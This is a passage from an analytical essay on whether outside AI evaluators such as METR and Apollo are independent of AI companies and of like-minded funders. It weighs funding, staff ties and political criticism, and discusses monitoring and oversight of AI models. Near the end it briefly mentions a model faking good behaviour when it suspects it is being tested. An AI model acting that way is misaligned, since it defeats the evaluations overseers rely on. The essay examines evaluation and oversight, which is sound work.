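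If Bass is right about the transfer, Moskovitz can no longer sell the shares and keep the money, which removes the simplest financial motive. Bak-Coleman anticipated this reply and considers it inadequate, because he objects to the structure, not to anyone's intentions. He has a point, since the foundation would still have more to give away if Anthropic prospered, and the groups it funds could reasonably hope for larger grants. On Bass's figures, a report that lowered Anthropic's value by 1% would cost the foundation about $77 million, more than all the commitments METR announced in August.

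Stan describes a similar dependence on a larger scale. Coefficient Giving's next wave of funding, which she puts at $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies going public. If that money arrives, organisations that study the dangers of AI will owe much of their growth to the success of AI companies.

A donor's shares may create a motive for bias, but they would affect a METR report only if the donor put pressure on METR or if METR's staff softened their findings in the hope of future grants. Bass doesn't document either. He wrote that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", which contradicts METR's statement that it accepts no funding from AI companies. He also wrote that many of METR's funders would collapse if Anthropic did, which can't be true of Pew, Packard or the Gates Foundation, because their wealth long predates Anthropic.

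METR's variety of donors is good evidence against the claim that it could not survive without Anthropic's success. It is weaker evidence against the milder claim that some donors have an interest in the outcome, because METR doesn't publish how much each donor gives. METR refuses company fees, so Anthropic can't threaten to stop paying it, but this doesn't affect what its donors own. Naming its donors helps more, since critics could not have looked for conflicts otherwise. METR could complete the disclosure by asking its largest donors whether they hold shares in the companies it assesses and printing the answers in each report.

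### What sponsorship does to medical research

Bak-Coleman links to a review from medicine, where researchers have studied the effects of funding for decades. Andreas Lundh and colleagues wrote the review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), for Cochrane, an organisation that collects and assesses medical research. They combined the findings of 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding.

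The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that a product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of 100 independent studies found a benefit, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions, and their conclusions matched their results less often. The review found no clear difference in how the two groups reported harms, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large difference.

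Lundh and colleagues found that the sponsored studies were about as good as the others on most standard measures of quality, and better at hiding from participants and researchers who was receiving which treatment. The bias probably came from decisions that these measures don't capture, such as comparing a new drug with too low a dose of an old one. Manufacturers may also fund trials of the products most likely to succeed, which would produce more favourable results without any distortion.

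This is a warning to evaluators who think careful methods are enough to protect them. A technically excellent test can still reassure people wrongly if the evaluator has agreed to examine only the model's safest uses. The review is most relevant when a company pays for a test of its own product, as with Apollo's fees and Anthropic's contract with Accenture. It is less relevant to METR, and it provides very little evidence about a charity whose donor owns shares in the company, because the reviewers compared manufacturers' funding with everything else.

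A drug company usually needs a successful trial before it can sell a product, but an AI company can generally release a model after a bad evaluation. That gives AI companies less reason to influence the result, at least until the law requires their models to pass. If governments make outside evaluation compulsory, the incentives will become more like those in medicine.

### Funders who share the worry

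The medical evidence concerns sponsors who want good news, which evaluators' donors in the AI safety camp may not. Open Philanthropy supported Apollo because it was worried about deceptive AI, and it would have learned something important if Apollo had found nothing. But such a funder may be more likely to renew a grant after a worrying result, because a reassuring one could suggest that the research is no longer needed.

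Funders can influence a field without anyone changing a result. Funders who believe in a danger tend to choose applicants who want to study it, and researchers who think scheming is a distraction are unlikely to apply for money to investigate it. After several years, a field can consist mostly of people who agree with its funders, even though they all reached that opinion honestly and without instruction.

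Conflict-of-interest rules are poorly suited to this problem. Apollo can exclude a researcher who owns OpenAI shares, but excluding everyone who takes scheming seriously would make no sense. The reasonable person in METR's test might trust an assessment less after learning that most of the evaluator's money came from people who expected a catastrophe. But the test, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, covers the conflicts of staff working on an assessment, not the beliefs of its funders.

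Critics often combine the two kinds of dependence. Curi reports that people have attacked evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism as well as to the companies they would police. Both criticisms may be fair, but they imply different biases. We would expect an evaluator that depended on Anthropic's success to be gentler with Anthropic than with OpenAI, and one that depended on frightened donors to exaggerate the dangers of both companies' models.

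Bass tries to unite the two. He argues that frightening reports make Anthropic's models look powerful and encourage regulation that favours the company. He says this raises the value of its shares, and so the money available for more frightening reports. The theory is possible but very hard to test, because Bass could interpret a reassuring report on Anthropic as METR protecting its funders' investment and an alarming one as METR promoting it. METR has published weaknesses in internal monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Bass's argument is consistent with either finding.

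Dependence on AI companies and dependence on like-minded funders require different remedies. Pooled fees or public money would make evaluators less dependent on individual AI companies, and a legal right of access would protect them if companies stopped inviting them. These measures wouldn't help much if the people distributing the money all shared the same view of AI. Reducing dependence on like-minded funders requires funders who disagree about how dangerous AI is, including some who would be pleased to learn that the danger is small. METR has moved in this direction by accepting money from general charities and a government. Apollo has done so by finding customers, but some of them may be the companies it evaluates.

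## Do evaluators accept that they belong to the AI safety camp?

An evaluator's donors give some idea of which camp it belongs to, but critics also want to know whether it admits this. An evaluator accepts that it belongs to the AI safety camp if it calls itself an AI safety organisation, and rejects this if it denies the label when someone applies it. It plays down its membership if it prefers other labels, such as "research nonprofit", while sharing people and meeting places with openly AI safety organisations.

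Showing that an evaluator plays down its ties to the AI safety camp takes the most evidence, because an organisation that never mentions the camp may have no ties to it, as seems to be true of Accenture. Accepting the safety label is also different from accepting the effective altruist one, since many people worry about losing control of AI without belonging to that movement. In September 2026, METR's critics mostly used the effective altruist label.

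### Apollo and the government testers

Apollo Research accepts the safety label and has applied it to itself in job adverts and on the Effective Altruism Forum. Customers who know Apollo as a seller of security software may never see the label. Its forum posts suggest that it expected to find sympathetic readers there, but posting there is not a claim to be an effective altruist organisation.

The British AI Security Institute plays down the "AI safety" label, but this classification is tentative. Its name no longer includes "safety", yet it still studies loss of control, and its former chief scientist has appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Ministers chose most of its vocabulary, and civil servants have limited freedom to announce a different allegiance, so the official wording is poor evidence of what the staff would call themselves.

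The US commerce secretary rejected the safety label on the testers' behalf when he renamed their institute CAISI in 2025. The change is firm evidence of what the administration wants, but of almost nothing about the staff. People also move between CAISI and the private evaluators, as Transluce's Conrad Stosz did.

### METR's "boring and neutral" approach

METR plays down the AI safety label. It presents itself mainly as a research organisation that finds evidence about AI, though its founder, Beth Barnes, calls herself an "alignment researcher" on LessWrong. In a comment there on why people hesitate to criticise AI companies, she gave as one reason a general wish to be "researchers / neutral experts rather than an advocacy group".

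METR's reasons for staying neutral are clearer in the comments on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and once advised METR, now works at Anthropic, and his post defends changes to the company's safety policy. Someone writing for METR, apparently Barnes, commented that METR tries to "be boring and neutral and straightforward, aim to explain not persuade". METR hopes this approach will keep an AI catastrophe from taking the world by surprise. If politicians become much more willing to act, METR could help them make better-informed decisions.

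On this account, METR stays neutral partly so that people will listen to it when it matters. That neutrality can still be sincere, just as a doctor who avoids politics to keep patients' trust can still treat them all honestly. But people who prepare for such a moment usually think it is likely, and most of them are in the AI safety camp.

In *The most important graph in AI right now*, an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in February 2025 and shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnes wanted to dispel the idea that experts would tell the public if it were time to panic. "I am an expert telling you you should freak out," she said. As a scientist, she wanted to add caveats to METR's figures, but she thought people should be very alarmed. She also expected most people to agree that getting AI's benefits sooner isn't worth even a 1% risk of destroying civilisation. Rudner wanted scientists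 to state such value judgements openly, and Barnes did so, but in an interview rather than in METR's research reports.

It is fairly certain that METR has not rejected the "AI safety" label. Its mission statement includes the camp's central worry, and METR did not deny a connection when it replied to critics in September. It is less certain whether METR deliberately plays the label down, because it may call its work research simply because the work is research. METR has also disclosed its staff's social ties in its reports, so people who look for the connection can find it.

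### Careers, offices and recruits

Many people in this field have moved between AI companies, grantmakers and evaluators. Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before leading METR, whose staff includes former Anthropic employees, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* (2026), an Argentine news report. Ajeya Cotra came to METR from Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky went from grantmaking to Anthropic. In 2023 he worked with METR to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, and he later revised such a policy for Anthropic, a company METR assesses.

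Evaluators also share people with one another. Bak-Coleman points out that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. He also cites Page Hedley, who runs an organisation called Guidelight. Hedley used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, one of METR's donors.

A former job is weak evidence of bias, because someone who has left OpenAI may still like the company, resent it or no longer care. Shares are a stronger reason for concern, but their owner can sell them. Barnes wrote that she had sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. In 2021, before she could sell them, she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of them.

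Evaluators can't divest themselves of friendships with AI company staff the way they can sell shares. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosted some of the companies' staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this disclosure and praises METR's candour, but argues that it understates the problem. Sharing a building has advantages, since evaluators may hear about new methods or concerns long before they are published. But an evaluator who writes a harsh report on a company may then have to work near the people it embarrasses.

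Evaluators also recruit through the movement's channels. Apollo placed forum adverts, and Barnes's complaint on the 80,000 Hours podcast that METR was "super starved for talent" also served as a job advert. The podcast has many capable listeners who already worry about AI, but probably few who think the worry is exaggerated.

### Two ways to count METR's staff

In the comments on Karnofsky's post, two people argued about how much of METR's staff comes from the AI safety camp. One wrote on METR's behalf and was evidently Barnes, because the other began a list of METR's staff with "You" and then described "Beth". The second was a LessWrong member who had been around effective altruism for at least a decade.

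*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* records Barnes's reply to a complaint that METR had used up too much of the community's talent. She wrote that only two or three current employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining METR. She said she tracked this when hiring because she didn't want to pull people away from other good work.

The critic replied that about half the people on METR's staff list had been around the AI safety community for four to eight years, and named 14 of them, including Barnes. Some had held summer fellowships at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied threats to humanity's survival. Others had joined student safety groups or worked for grantmakers such as Open Philanthropy and Longview.

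Barnes went through the list one person at a time. She did not count part-time contracts, grantmaking or fellowships as full-time technical work, and pointed out that METR had hired one of the researchers straight from university. She also added a colleague the critic had missed, and admitted that she had overstated the first version of her claim.

The two counts are compatible because they measure different things. Barnes's count is better for judging whether METR has taken experienced researchers away from other projects, and a commenter agreed that it had not done so to a significant degree. The critic's count is better for judging who belongs to the camp, because the camp is a community that can include people who have never held a technical safety job, such as a summer fellow or a grantmaker.

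The critic's method is rough, however. Someone who has spent a decade in a community will recognise its well-known members and overlook newer ones, and recognising a name does not prove what that person believes. Barnes's side of the exchange is good evidence of a connection to the camp, because she assumed that METR should avoid taking people from the camp's other projects. An organisation with no such connection would have little reason to care about that.

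### Amodei's endorsement

These ties became a public issue in September 2026 because of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026). He argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. As a first step, he proposed that each frontier company take in embedded evaluators, "such as METR", who would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models, including how it trained them. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to taking them in immediately.

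The endorsement put METR in an awkward position. One of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down was the attack on Hugging Face, and he linked to METR's investigation of it as evidence. He also named METR as an organisation that could help verify a slowdown, though METR had not campaigned for one.

### The attacks from the right

The *New York Post* attacked METR on 15 September in *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists* (Barrabi, 2026). Barrabi traced the group's roots to leading figures in effective altruism and questioned its claim to independence. He also mentioned that Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive imprisoned for fraud, had been associated with the movement and was one of Anthropic's biggest early investors.

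METR does have a link to effective altruism, since it grew out of a centre that Open Philanthropy funded. Its link to Bankman-Fried is much weaker, because it depends on his investment in Anthropic and not on anything METR did. Barrabi also complained about METR staff's supposed views on borders and pronouns, which have no obvious bearing on testing whether a model can break into a computer network. He described METR as a team that could "regulate AI", although Amodei had proposed that evaluators verify and report, without any power to give orders.

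David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, also questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to El Destape. Two days after the *Post* article, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made the broader charge in the *Washington Examiner* that Anthropic's allies were backing organisations that warn about AI.

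Conservative groups took up the subject too. In *Don't Put These Woke Globalists In Charge Of American Artificial Intelligence*, Rasley wrote that he would be less sceptical of the rush to build AI if some model had the Bible and America's founding documents as its highest values. Better testing would not satisfy this objection, which is about whose values should guide AI. Even if METR could measure a model's hacking ability perfectly, Rasley would still have reason to ask who decides what counts as good behaviour.

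Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) makes the argument in more detail. The group campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, the experts and officials who sought to limit disinformation on social media. It sees the same pattern in AI, where "ostensibly neutral experts" use alarm about safety to become overseers. In its account, safety organisations publicise frightening incidents, philanthropists pay for journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear creates demand for evaluators.

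This reasonably describes how people can gain power by defining a problem, and it resembles Gieryn's account of professions that expand into new territory. The evidence about evaluators is thinner. Aviv Ovadya, one of the group's main examples of someone who moved from policing speech to AI, founded a different organisation, the AI & Democracy Foundation. The group's case against METR rests partly on the chief executive's views on immigration and on METR's collaboration with RAND, which gets more than half its funding from the federal government. Federal money is an odd reason to distrust METR if the main complaint is that METR serves Anthropic.

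Many people in the AI safety camp are unhappy with Anthropic, although several of the critics above treat the two as one bloc. Mowshowitz (2026), who shares many of the camp's worries, calls the company frustrating in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and describes its safety culture as relatively strong but still inadequate. An evaluator wholeheartedly in the camp might therefore be harder on Anthropic than one outside it.

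### Gyges on independence, staff and authority

Gyges published a more careful attack on 16 September, arguing that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it lacked independence, it had too few staff, and Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR had.

Gyges compared METR with an accounting firm. The law would bar an accountant with close personal ties to a client from working on that client's audit, and it would be a problem if the accountant's managers had such ties. Gyges thought that by this standard METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. The standard is fair, because Amodei had invited the comparison with banking supervision. But a conflicted accountant is easy to replace, because accountancy is a large profession. Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public, which METR could easily afford.

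Gyges noted that METR had told the press it had about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluated models directly, while Anthropic employed thousands of people. Anthropic later announced, on 15 October, that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people moved into the company's offices, which would put about a sixth of METR's staff at a single company.

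Six people are too few to monitor everything Anthropic does, as a bank supervisor's office might try to do with a bank. They could examine one important claim, such as whether AI is speeding up the company's research, and METR published an assessment of that question in November. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and Accenture, and says it is talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face.

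Barnes had conceded part of this point in an earlier LessWrong comment. She wrote that METR was "somewhat capacity constrained" and could not promise every leading company a thorough evaluation at short notice. It also wanted to avoid "safety-washing" companies, or making them look more closely supervised than they are. But she thought the companies' unwillingness to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's size. As one example of a less labour-intensive arrangement, she said a METR employee could observe a company's processes from inside, which is close to what Amodei later proposed.

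Gyges's argument about authority is the hardest to answer. Real regulation is compulsory, whereas Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, and METR's staff know this. METR's older contracts gave it even less authority. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of their review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. But an unused veto can still influence a report, because the reviewers know that a harsh enough conclusion may never be published.

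METR worked under better terms in its November assessment, when Anthropic could redact evidence but could not stop METR from disclosing any redactions. Only a law could fully answer Gyges. Amodei (2026) has since proposed one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with embedded evaluators among its five principles.

Such a law would make METR's conservative critics more worried. Gyges and Foundation for Freedom Online both distrust METR, but no single reform would satisfy them both. Gyges thinks evaluators have too little power over companies, while the foundation fears that evaluators will have too much power over what AI systems are allowed to say.

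### The White House and METR's replies

On 18 September, Curi reported in Axios that some White House officials shared the doubts about evaluators' ties to AI companies. She also reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an employee had just left Anthropic to work at METR.

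METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation finished, and METR has said it takes no funding from frontier companies. The first reply is relevant because it means the investigator was not assessing a company that their spouse helped to govern, but it doesn't cover later work. METR has since agreed to place staff inside OpenAI, and the marriage would be a good reason to keep this investigator off that team. METR's own policy already includes the question of what a reasonable outsider would think of such a tie.

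Neither reply addressed effective altruism. METR answered the charge that it was close to the companies but not the charge that it was close to the movement. This is an example of playing down the connection, although a spokesperson may also have thought that a question about a movement with no membership list was not worth answering.

The alternatives Curi described have their own conflicts. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models, which would replace friendly evaluators with direct competitors. The contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI for clients and is not known as part of the AI safety camp. But its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Axios that many existing evaluations look only at performance and leave out critical matters, such as how often models create software vulnerabilities.

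METR's published reviews of Anthropic are better evidence than its replies that it does not exist to protect the company. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report had not adequately supported the claim that the risk was very low.

METR's verdict on the next report was more mixed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought these models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The first conclusion suggests that METR doesn't exaggerate danger, and the second that it doesn't shield Anthropic. This evidence is limited, because Anthropic had some control over what METR could publish, and a friendly critic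 can question a company's reasoning while accepting its reassuring conclusion. Even so, the reviews are hard to reconcile with a simple bias in either direction.

### The complaint from inside the camp

Some people in the AI safety camp complain that evaluators are too reticent, and too dependent on AI companies, to do much about the danger from AI.

One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that around 2023 the community had to choose between two plans. Some people, including the commenter, wanted to tell policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast and that they should slow it down. Others preferred conditional commitments such as responsible scaling policies, which relied on evaluators to measure dangerous abilities. The commenter estimated that about 60% of the community's talent and money went into the second plan, and said that evaluation work, especially at METR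 and Apollo, became the most popular and prestigious work in AI safety.

The second plan depended on companies keeping their commitments. Karnofsky's post was about Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause unilaterally, and critics concluded that evaluators had spent years measuring thresholds that no longer bound anyone. One commenter replied that METR and Apollo had moved away from that strategy at least a year earlier. The commenter was unsure what METR was trying to achieve instead, but was willing to believe that it helps when people understand what is going on.

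The same commenter was glad that METR's staff had become more public and had begun "calling directly for regulations". Critics outside the camp could cite the same statements as proof that METR is secretly an advocacy group. METR cannot please both audiences by adjusting its tone. Criticism from both sides doesn't show that it has found the right balance either, since an organisation can be both too close to a movement in its choice of research and too timid towards companies in what it publishes.

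*Measuring is not enough anymore*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, criticizes research that predicts AI's general abilities. The author, who has done such research, is "less proud" of it after seeing how people read it, and considers METR's time horizon graph the most prominent example. The author believes researchers should think more about whom an experiment will inform and what those readers will do with the results. The author praises most of METR's other work, including its recent studies of whether people can monitor models effectively.

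This advice is hard to follow neutrally. Every researcher has to decide which questions are useful, but one who drops a project because an accurate result might encourage investors is choosing evidence by the effect it will have. METR's communication norms warn against telling people only what an evaluator thinks they should conclude, and the same worry applies when evaluators measure only what will lead readers to the conclusion they think is right.

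Barnes has given some support to the complaint about closeness. In her comment mentioning neutral experts, she wrote that many researchers, including her, had felt unable to share honest criticism of AI companies beyond a few people they trusted. She blamed confidentiality agreements, the wish to stay neutral, and the companies' informal power, such as their ability to collaborate less or make life harder for a critic's colleagues. Apparent scientific restraint may therefore sometimes be caution about a company's reaction, and outsiders can't easily tell which it is.

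### The small-field defence

AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. Much of this is true. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how a test can go wrong, such as when a model fakes good behaviour because it suspects it is being tested. For years, few people outside the AI companies and the AI safety camp studied that problem, so any organisation that hired experts in it would have ended up with staff who knew each other. That is enough to explain why METR has former OpenAI employees, without assuming bad motives.

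The small size of the field may explain why an evaluator has a conflict of interest, but the conflict remains, and readers can still have good reason to doubt the evaluation. Anthropic's own criteria include independence as well as expertise, which are harder to find in one person when few people are qualified.

Scarcity explains why evaluators hire from AI companies, but not why METR chose to work in a building that hosts those companies' staff, or why an evaluator would recruit mainly through the effective altruism movement. Someone who designs secure networks or investigates industrial accidents could learn much of the work, and might not share the camp's assumptions. According to the critic's list, METR has taken on people from student groups and grantmaking who had no full-time technical safety experience, so it is evidently willing to train newcomers.

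Evaluators can reduce the effect of the remaining ties without waiting for the field to grow. They can keep people with close friends at a company from writing the conclusions about it, and disclose such friendships in each report, as METR has done in general terms. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Repeatable tests are especially useful here because someone with no friends in the field can rerun them and check the results. Outsiders can't do that when the evidence comes from a company's confidential records, as it now does in some of METR's most important work.
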